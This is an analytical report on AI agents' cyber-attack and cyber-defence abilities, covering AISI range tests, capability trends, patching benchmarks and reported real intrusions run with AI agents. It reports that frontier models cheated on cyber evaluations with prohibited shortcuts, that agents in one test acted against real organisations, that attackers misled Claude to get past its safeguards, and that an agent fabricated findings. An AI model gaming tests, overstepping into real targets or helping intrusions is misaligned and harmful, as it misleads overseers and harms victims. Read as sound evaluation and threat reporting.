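Some of these successes may not reflect the skill that the exercise was meant to test. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that all five models examined, from OpenAI and Anthropic, had taken shortcuts or done things that the rules prohibited. An agent that gets the flag by a route its testers did not foresee may still be showing a kind of ingenuity that would help a real attacker, but it has not shown that it can do the exercise.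 (In one incident that AISI disclosed, agents in a range test went further and acted against real organisations.)

AISI also has a range called Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The newest models in the first study averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 could finish it at first. These failures were weak evidence that AI agents are bad at attacking factories, because AISI warned that Mythos Preview had got stuck in the ordinary office computers that come before the industrial equipment. In May, the later version finished the range in 3 of 10 runs. Even so, a seven-step simulation probably requires little knowledge of how the engineers at one particular plant run their machines, which Slayton found so expensive in the Stuxnet case.

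The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It has a planted route to the database, no defensive software and no staff watching for intruders, and the agent faces no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

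### How fast the scores are rising

In its May 2026 work on the rate of progress, AISI used the isolated exercises because two ranges were too few to show a trend. It measured the length of each exercise by the time a human expert would need, then estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of the longest exercise the model could solve 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per exercise.

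AISI then fitted an exponential curve to the time horizons of the leading models. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of AI agents on cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes at the slower rate and to 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than expected at either rate, and AISI did not know whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

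AISI could not precisely measure the time horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because its exercises had become too easy to show how hard a task the models could manage. The longest exercise takes a human expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did so on the sixth too once AISI lifted the limit on tokens.

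The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the exercises and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and it had few timings for the longest six. The token limit makes every model look weaker than it is, especially recent ones, which gain the most from larger token budgets. AISI later found that raising such limits changes both how hard a task the models can solve and how fast the frontier appears to move. But the result did not depend on any single model, since the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when models were left out one at a time.

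Other researchers have found similar rates. AISI calculates from the work of METR, a non-profit that measures AI agents' abilities, that time horizons on software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which tested models with the help of ten security professionals. Lyptus found that attack skills had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. It also estimated that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could solve three-hour tasks with a 50% success rate. Models can solve much longer tasks at a 50% success rate than at 80%, so the three hours can't be compared directly with Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. The doubling times are easier to compare, and all three are between four and six months for the period since 2024.

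These results don't predict how agents would perform on a defended network. An agent may need only ten minutes for a task that takes an expert a day but fail at one the same expert does in five minutes. The time horizon is therefore useful for tracking progress, but it doesn't measure what an agent could do in its first eight hours inside a bank's network.

### Zero Energy

By the summer of 2026, AISI needed a harder range. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The range imitates the internal network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), it has separate corporate, management and research areas. It also has protections that a careful company would use, such as a dedicated workstation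 for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for signs of attack.

The agent had to take administrative control of the research area, with no planted route to follow. It received only that goal and a machine connected to the network, and had no login details or internet access.

AISI tested three OpenAI models. Constantin reports that it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November.

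| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Several headlines used those figures, although the typical run took three times as long. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares passing a test with building one, and does not show how long human attackers would have needed.

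The model succeeded in all twelve runs but may not always succeed, since a model with a 78% success rate would have about a one in twenty chance of the same result. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every run, and the difference between the two models is far too large to be luck. AISI notes that Sol might have done better with more time, a larger budget or different instructions.

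The Astra models' methods also surprised AISI. The models formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges, where a planted weakness gave agents less reason to do original research. It judged that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating, particularly its criterion about novel attacks.

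AISI had switched off the safeguards of all three models. Its results are therefore a better guide to what someone could do with an equally capable model that had no effective safeguards than to what an ordinary customer could do with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The test's most serious limitation as a guide to real networks is that nobody was defending this one. Automatic protection ran on the machines, but there was no security operations centre, and no person or AI system responded to alarms. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would give a night shift plenty of time to notice an intruder, and an agent that learns by experiment will presumably cause some errors that a monitoring team could see. The agent might also learn to be stealthier if detection had consequences. The test could not measure how well defenders would detect the agent or how well it would adapt.

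AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The agents still had no login details, but they started in roughly the position of an intruder who already has a foothold. If GPT-6.2 Astra could get past the outer layer only half the time, it would have succeeded about six times instead of twelve with a correct set-up. In the next version, AISI plans to test one starting point outside the network and another inside it, which would measure breaking in separately from attacking the internal services.

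Two further concessions made the machines easier to attack. AISI turned off some Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they did not work well on the range's virtual machines. The machines' latest patches also predated September 2026, so they were at least two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. An agent could have used flaws that already had public fixes, though AISI's description of original research suggests that the models did more than that. Many real companies would be just as far behind on patches, judging by the British survey that Murphy and Stone cite.

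The effect of the range's size on the results is harder to judge. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. A larger network would have taken longer to explore, but would also have given the agents employees to deceive and more mistakes to exploit. The goal was also narrow. The agents had to take control of one area, but did not have to find the valuable research, copy it out unnoticed or hold the company to ransom.

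AISI expects that a better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve on these results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so there is no direct comparison with Anthropic's or Google's models.

An attacker's profit depends on both the cost of each run and how often runs succeed. At $168 a run, an attacker who always succeeded would profit from any victim worth more than that, but one who succeeded once in a hundred runs would need victims worth more than $16,800. Zero Energy provides the cost per run, but not the success rate against a defended network, because nobody was defending the network. The $168 also covers only the use of the model, not the other costs of an attack, such as turning stolen data into money.

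### Tests on real software

An agent attacking a range can try many machines and needs only one way through. Breaking a particular product can be harder, because the agent has no other target to try if the product is well made. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that uses real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

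Irregular, a security firm that also helped to build AISI's advanced exercises, found a clear improvement in these tests too, and the average success rate on its tests of complete attacks rose from 27% to 59%. Both models did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's labels are only a rough guide to what an AI agent finds difficult. The results are still worth comparing with those from Zero Energy, because the model that solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run failed more than a third of the time on the easiest challenges against real products. An agent that can take over a whole simulated company therefore cannot necessarily break into any product its user names.

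CAISI uses a test called ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The agent receives a vulnerable version of V8 together with the patch that fixed it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It therefore measures the step that shortens the time to exploit after a patch comes out, and not the ability to find an unknown flaw. CAISI also uses CTF-Archive, a collection of difficult capture-the-flag exercises. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, gives these scores:

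| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on one test and slightly behind on the other, so which model is best at hacking depends on the task. CAISI combines results from several tests into a single scale, similar to a chess rating, on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. For example, 400 more points would raise a model's chance of success on a task from 50% to about 91%.

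ExploitBench scores give credit for partial progress, but a criminal would care far more about how often a model achieves the most serious outcome, the power to run any code on the target. In a joint test by CAISI and AISI in July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% without ever achieving that outcome. The leading models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

### How far behind open-weight models are

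To measure the head start that closed models give defenders, AISI takes a new open-weight model, finds an older closed model with about the same score, and counts the months between the two releases.

In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6, released in February, on the isolated exercises, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

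On The Last Ones, the lag was longer. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading model for this kind of work. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. But they may be more relevant to an attacker who wants an agent to work alone, since models can apparently catch up on single skills before they catch up on long tasks.

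CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the US frontier by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, but that figure covers all of the model's abilities, not only hacking. The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI notes that DeepSeek V4 looked about equal to leading American models on the tests DeepSeek selected, but fell behind on several that CAISI committed to in advance, including CTF-Archive.

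Open-weight models are often much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though the extra attempts would help little if they all stopped at the same step.

Safeguards did little to slow these models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused the ten tasks that involved writing exploits. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused an exercise, but this was only a small obstacle.

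AISI cautioned that its July comparison did not predict whether open-weight models would match the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Early evidence from Kimi K3 was mixed. TechInformed reports that its maker, Moonshot AI, released the weights after the joint test. In that test, Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs, three months after AISI announced that Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it. But Kimi K3 averaged only 17 steps, close to the 16 averaged by the five-month-old Opus 4.6 and well below the 28.5 averaged by the best American models at the time.

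OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between March and June 2027. It could appear later if there is another jump like April's, or sooner if the gap keeps narrowing as it has since 2025.

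## Controlled tests of AI agents that defend networks and repair code

Researchers have tested defensive AI agents mostly on two jobs, repairing flawed code and protecting a running system while another agent attacks it. These tests are separate from the ranges that frontier models have beaten. Nobody was defending those ranges, so the results provide little evidence of how an AI defender would do.

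### How a system repairs a flaw without help

Automatic repair usually starts from an input that crashes the program, found by a fuzzer or a language model. The crash proves the flaw is real. For Packhorse, the input would be a malformed compressed file. An agent then reads the crash report and the code, looks for the cause and writes a patch. The system rebuilds the program, runs it on the same input to see whether it still crashes, and runs the project's own tests to see whether everything else still works. If a check fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again.

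A patch can pass these checks without fully fixing the flaw, because the bad file may be only one of thousands that trigger it. It can also break behaviour that the project's programmers didn't think to test. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* therefore distinguishes a plausible patch, which passes the checks, from a correct one, which no program can fully verify.

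### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of such systems was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source programs. They wrote most of the flaws for the contest so that models could not recall the fixes from training data. Seven teams' systems then worked for about 143 hours without human help.

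Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws, so some accounts still quote lower percentages. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these at the time. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later counted 25, of which the teams patched 12, in *SoK*, a study written by competitors and organisers.

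DARPA also announced a cost of about $152 per task. The *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of any successful task, which includes proving that a flaw exists or judging whether a warning is genuine, as well as repairing code. Even by that definition, the figure looks low. The teams spent $359,000 in total, enough for about 2,360 successes at $152 each, but Zhang and colleagues counted only 590 submissions after removing duplicates. The average presumably includes the duplicates, since one team's system malfunctioned and submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

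The cost per correct patch is more useful to a defender than the advertised $152. The winner, Team Atlanta, spent about $103,000 and submitted 31 correct patches, or roughly $3,300 each. The runner-up, Trail of Bits, spent about $2,100 each. These figures include the cost of finding the flaws and of failed attempts. They are probably still cheap compared with a security engineer's time, but are roughly 14 to 22 times the advertised figure.

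Many of the systems broke down, so the scores reflect reliability as well as how well AI can repair code. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to stability. Building one large program, Wireshark, produced about a terabyte of files, which probably filled the disks of two leading teams' systems and stopped them from scoring any more points. Another team lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission software. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

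### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, the crash for each of the 63 flaws under laboratory conditions, to separate skill at repair from engineering problems. Its patches for 53 flaws passed every automatic check, but two experts read those patches and found that 20 were wrong. A simple research agent did worse, with 26 wrong out of 57. The top two teams in the competition did better, but 16% and 21% of their submitted patches were wrong.

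In February 2026 the winning team repeated the exercise with newer models. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) covers ten combinations of model and coding agent, each tried on 63 flaws. The researchers reviewed all 630 results by hand. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 flaws, up from 33 for Claude Code with a 2025 model. Among patches that passed the tests, about 20% from the best combinations and about 40% from the weakest were still wrong. The team ran each combination only once, so small differences between combinations mean little.

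Team Atlanta classified the errors in 145 incorrect patches. Most often, the agent had removed the flaw but changed the program's normal behavior. In other cases, it had stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for example by enlarging a block of memory when the real mistake was in how its size was calculated. In others, it had found the right place but added a check that was too weak.

Models may also have seen the answers before. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) first tested agents on an older set of 300 real flaws whose fixes were already public. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of them. But about a quarter of the patches from three leading agents closely resembled those human developers had written years before. The resemblance doesn't prove that an agent remembered the fix, since a simple flaw may have only one sensible repair, but it makes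 the high score hard to trust.

For their own benchmark, Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the same programs and rewrote the surrounding code so that the historical patch no longer fitted. They also tested the patches much more thoroughly, generating many variants of the crashing input to catch patches that blocked only the original, and many harmless inputs to catch patches that changed normal behaviour. Eleven agents attempted 213 repairs.

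| Agent | Original crash gone | All crash variants gone | Normal behaviour kept | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta's system) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

The best agent stopped the original crash almost every time but properly repaired three in five flaws. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 a task improved the results very little.

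The 59% is probably too low for software in general. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause is away from where the program crashes, and only 92 of the 300 older flaws were like that. Such flaws appear harder to repair. *Prism* (2026) reports that its own repair system fixed 13 of 21 of this kind (62%) and 64 of the other 71 (90%). The benchmark also fails any patch whose output differs from the reference repair's on even one harmless input, though a maintainer might accept some of those differences.

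Other results vary widely. Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, judged only 24.8% of 319 AI-written patches for Java programs fully correct, with success ranging from 0% to 45% depending on the type of flaw. *PatchIsland* reports that its system repaired 84 of 92 flaws in its developers' own evaluation. Differences in models, flaws and checks could account for most of this range. Results are more consistent in showing that elaborate special-purpose systems no longer have an advantage. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared four designs and found that general-purpose coding agents did best, and in PatchBench both Codex and Claude Code beat the competition's three top systems. A small project could therefore use an ordinary coding agent instead of a competition system that needs a cluster of servers.

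Someone would still need to read the patches. If an agent sent the Packhorse volunteers 30 patches that had passed every test, and its error rate were between 20% and 40%, six to twelve would be wrong. The test results would not show which, so the volunteers would have to understand all 30. An incomplete patch can also do harm once it is public, because it shows attackers where to look while users believe they are safe.

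Two methods reduce the amount of reviewing but do not eliminate it. Team Atlanta had several agents repair the same flaw and another model choose among the results. The chosen patches matched or beat those of the best single agent, and three candidates gave most of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues observed that the more accurate competition systems tested patches against several crashing inputs, fuzzed the repaired program or had a model criticise the patch. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) nonetheless concludes that technical checks alone may not establish that a patch is trustworthy.

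### Contests between attacking and defending agents

Repair tests have no opponent, but Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, had teams of AI agents compete against each other on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. They ran 23 matches between two teams, which gave 46 team results. In each match, the teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, and all the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

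| What counts as success | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker gets into the opponent's machine | 13 of 46 | 28.3% |
| The defender patches at least one flaw | 25 of 46 | 54.3% |
| The defender also keeps every service fully available | 11 of 46 | 23.9% |
| The defender also keeps the opponent out | 7 of 46 | 15.2% |

The 54.3% is the share of defending teams that fixed at least one flaw, though it is sometimes misread as the share of flaws fixed. Nobody knows how many flaws the machines contained, because the platform does not publish a list. The gap between 54.3% and 28.3% is statistically significant. If the true rates were equal, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The gap disappears when the defender also has to keep its services running. The defending agents often damaged their own machines, for instance by changing remote-login settings unrelated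 to the flaw.

Forty-six results are too few to establish the near parity between attack and defence that Balassone and colleagues describe under the stricter definitions. For the strictest definition, their data are compatible with anything from a defender's lead of about 4 percentage points to an attacker's lead of about 30.

The defenders' success rate also depends heavily on how success is defined. Attackers got into 13 machines, so 33 of the 46 defenders, or 72%, were never breached. Most of those 33 do not count as complete defences, because the defender patched nothing or interrupted a service, and under that stricter definition the success rate falls to 15%. Many of the 33 were safe because the attacker ran out of time or made mistakes. The two sides also had unequal tasks, since the defender had full control of its machine from the start while the attacker had only an address.

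The first two authors, Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches, work for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, the agent software every team used. The paper ends by urging defenders to adopt such tools. This doesn't discredit the data, which the authors publish match by match and which include many failures by their own software. But the agents needed some human guidance, and both the model and the software are now old. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites the study as evidence that defending agents "out-patch attackers", but omits the conditions under which their lead disappeared.

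*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports similar 20-minute matches on ten machines, but between different models. It uses the same CAI software as the first study, so it is not an independent check on that study.

### Defending a network in real time

A company's defender has to protect many machines and notice intruders as well as fix flaws. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a test closer to this. An attacking agent tried to collect flags from two simulated networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, and could complete its attack on both when nobody defended them. The researchers then added AI defenders in several arrangements, including a separate agent on each machine and a single agent controlling the whole network.

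In one arrangement on the larger network, a single defender sat at a chokepoint, a machine that the researchers expected the attacker to pass through. The attacker still took 21 of the 30 flags against one defending model and 20 against another, about a third fewer than without a defender. The defence cost less than $3, which would be good value for a company whose customer records were on a machine that the attacker failed to reach, but it would not protect records on the other machines. Tests on defended ranges should report more than whether the attacker won, because slowing or limiting an intrusion is also useful.

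Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested a different approach, which hardens a system before a real attack. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes the method, in which a "red" agent attacks a system and a "blue" agent repairs it, in repeated rounds. They report that this raises the success rate of repairs. That is plausible given the errors that Team Atlanta found, because an attacker that returns after each patch will expose one that blocks only a single crashing input. It is less likely to expose a patch that breaks normal behaviour, which was the most common error, because an attacker has no reason to check whether the program still works. The laboratory tested its own method, and hardening in rounds doesn't test whether an agent can spot an intruder in time.

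Mayoral-Vilches reports a trial of an AI defender from Alias Robotics on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower. The defender contained attacks that completely took over the same robots when they were undefended. Alias Robotics tested its own product on only two robots, so the result is encouraging mainly as a demonstration that such an agent can run on real equipment.

A score for network defence also depends heavily on the attacker. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) examines a benchmark for programs that learn to defend a simulated network, where lower scores are worse. The same defender averaged about −100 against one attacker and −1,116 against another, called Wrecker.

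### Whether defence looks weak because researchers measure it less

A shortage of tests does not explain the results for code repair. PatchBench alone has 213 tasks, about three times the 70 isolated exercises in AISI's comparison of open-weight models. Stricter tests have also made defence look worse. The best agent's score fell from 97% to 59% when researchers checked its work properly.

The evidence on live network defence consists of short matches on single machines, a few simulated networks and a pair of robots, and much of it comes from one company. AISI has put successive frontier models through the same attack exercises and ranges, so it can estimate that their time horizon doubles every few months. The defence tests are too scattered to support a similar estimate for detecting and expelling intruders. Their results, good or poor, are weak evidence of how well agents can defend live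 networks and whether they are ready to do so.

The timing of the tests also makes the defensive agents look weak. The best agent in PatchBench used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed every run on Zero Energy, so comparing the agent's 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes out of twelve compares an older defender with a newer attacker. The Astra models may well be much better at repair too, because finding the true cause of a crash requires the kind of hypothesis testing that AISI saw them do.

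Both kinds of test also give the agent an easier task than it would face in practice. An attacker in Zero Energy met no human defenders. A repair agent in PatchBench received a working example of the crash and all the tools to rebuild the program, and it did not have to persuade a maintainer to accept its patch, support old versions or get a hospital to install the patch.

Attackers can check their results more easily than defenders can, and better benchmarks will not change that. An attacker finds out at once whether an exploit works, so it can run eleven agents and use whichever succeeds. In PatchBench, 146 of the 213 tasks (69%) were solved by at least one of the eleven agents, compared with 59% for the best agent alone. A defender can use those extra ten percentage points only if it can tell which patches are correct, and most projects' automatic checks would have approved many of the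 wrong ones.

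## Reports of real attacks carried out with AI agents

Real intrusions supply what AISI's ranges lacked: working organisations, staff who might notice, and attackers with something to gain. But nobody designs them as measurements. A case becomes public because somebody saw part of it and chose to publish, so it matters who reported it and how much they could see. (Agents have also broken into real systems during tests with no attacker giving the order, which is a different problem.)

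### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Over the next ten days the company banned the accounts it could identify and told the victims and the authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

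Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and got past the model's safeguards by misleading it about the purpose of the job. After that, they mostly approved the move from looking at a network to attacking it, the use of stolen logins to go further in, and the choice of what to take. In one example, the model took one to four hours to break in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving permission. In another, the model spent two to six hours going through a database and the person five to twenty minutes. The group appears to have later handed its access to other teams for longer operations.

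If people did only 10% to 20% of the labour, the same staff could run five to ten times as many intrusions as they could by hand. That would be a big gain even if no single intrusion went better than before. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the percentage, which could understate the human role if it measures time, because an approval takes a few minutes but decides whether the attack goes ahead. Anthropic's main evidence for autonomy is the pace, which peaked at thousands of requests, several of them a second. No person could send requests that fast, but a simple script could, so the pace alone is little evidence of how much of the judgement was the model's.

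The model also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, listing logins that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check all of its output, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside security researchers complained, with reason, that they could not check the account. Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, the traces of an attack (such as network addresses) that other organisations can look for in their own records. Only Anthropic holds the logs. It also sells the model and argues in its report that the abilities the spies used make Claude crucial for defence. But no company gains much by admitting that spies got its product to work for them. The basic story is probably right, but the 80% to 90% figure is best treated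 as Anthropic's rough guess.

Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reported that experts had been saying for months that fully autonomous attacks were 12 to 18 months away. Investigators announced the first supposed examples the following summer.

### JADEPUFFER

Ransomware attacks lock up a victim's data and demand payment for its return. On 1 July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig described what it believes is the first such attack run from start to finish by a language model, and named the attacker JADEPUFFER. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER* that the agent got into one server, used it to reach a second server that held a company's working databases, encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. The agent used more than 600 distinct pieces of code.

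Sysdig published much more than Anthropic had, including the agent's code, exact times and the addresses it used. The first server appears to have been a decoy, since Clark mentions text planted there for an intruder to read. That would explain why the record is so detailed. The agent acted on the planted text in a way that made sense only if it had understood what the text said. Its code was also full of comments explaining the reason for each action, which people rarely write in code they will use once. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could still have been running it. The timing is harder to reconcile with a person running it. After a login failed, the agent took 31 seconds to send a correct fix of several steps, and it got in 11 seconds later.

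"Start to finish" is still too strong. The agent entered the second server with an administrator's password, and Clark does not know where it came from. A person may have supplied it, in which case the agent already had access when it began its main attack. Sysdig also never saw the operator's instructions. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) cites the security company NCC Group as saying that people chose the target and set up the infrastructure. In Scholes's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), Aaron Walton of Expel, another security company, makes the same objection and adds that the person in charge looked unskilled.

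The case for "unskilled" is strong, because the extortion could not have worked. The agent locked the records with a random key that it displayed once and never saved, so the victim could not have recovered them even by paying. The payment address in the note appears as an example in programmers' manuals, but it is also a live Bitcoin wallet with 737 transactions. Clark can't tell whether the model copied the address from memory or the operator owns it. The agent wrote in its comments that it had copied the databases elsewhere before deleting them, but Sysdig found no sign of a copy. Around that time ZeroFox, which tracks criminal forums, judged that attacks by autonomous agents were unreliable and likely to produce extortion demands that did not work.

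This was a failure for the criminal, but the victim still lost the data. In some respects, victims are worse off with a criminal who can't return their data than with one who can.

Other companies wrote about JADEPUFFER at length, but not all of their accounts are independent confirmation. WatchGuard's *Ransomware* entry on the case, for example, takes details from Sysdig's report.

### Intrusions into governments

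In August 2026 the Israeli company Dream reported that AI agents had broken into the systems of an Asian government over four days in July. OODA Loop's *China-linked hackers hit Taiwan in unprecedented autonomous AI cyber attack* reports that up to eight agents worked at once and changed tactics when blocked. Liu reports for CNN in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* that the agents mapped 21 government systems, took over 85 accounts and extracted about 2,500 personnel records. Lagonsin (2026) adds in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* that the attack moved on to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

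Dream does not name the country, but Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* reports that a person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times it was Taiwan. The stolen data were also in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan's government uses. Internal messages connected with the hacking tool were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. That is weak evidence about who sent the agents, and neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed their origin.

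Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs then confirmed the attacks, which makes this the best-corroborated of the three main cases, but it did not confirm that they were autonomous. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* quotes officials describing a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents, while Dream says the agents decided what to do next without human intervention. Both descriptions could be true if people did part of the campaign by hand and left the agents alone for the rest. Dream and some experts call this "the first fully autonomous attack on a government", but nobody has published a breakdown of which accounts or records the agents took and which people took by hand.

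The two also disagree about how bad it was. In *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, Blanchard and Satter (2026) report that the ministry said the affected bodies had successfully "handled" the incident. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) adds that the government's monitors had spotted unusual activity in July, before Dream went public. Both sides have an interest in their accounts, since a government would want to appear to have handled an attack and a security company would want its discovery to seem alarming. The ministry did acknowledge in its monthly report that attackers using AI agents had broken into a cloud service and caused a data leak.

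*資通安全網路月報* (2026), the same report from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, also states that government bodies reported 145 security incidents in July, the month of the AI attack. The total, which included 62 incidents from exercises, was 0.62 times the number a year earlier. However, a single campaign can do a lot of damage without showing up in the total, and so can incidents that nobody notices.

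The attackers' own records give a clearer view of the people behind two other campaigns against governments. Trend Micro used leaked conversations to trace a group that compromised six government bodies in Mexico between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, while an agent supported it at every stage. In November 2026 the security company CloudSEK found an unprotected server belonging to Silent Lynx, a group of suspected Kazakh spies. The server held more than a dozen gigabytes of stolen documents, tools and records of a hacker's dealings with an agent. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a person giving the agent instructions in Russian, sometimes from a phone. The agent gathered information and erased traces, and it had permission to run certain destructive commands without asking.

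Silent Lynx mainly used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2025 Anthropic could watch the spies' requests, study them and close their accounts. No supplier can do this when a group runs an open-weight model on its own machines, and outsiders learn about this use only if the group leaves a server open.

### ARTEX

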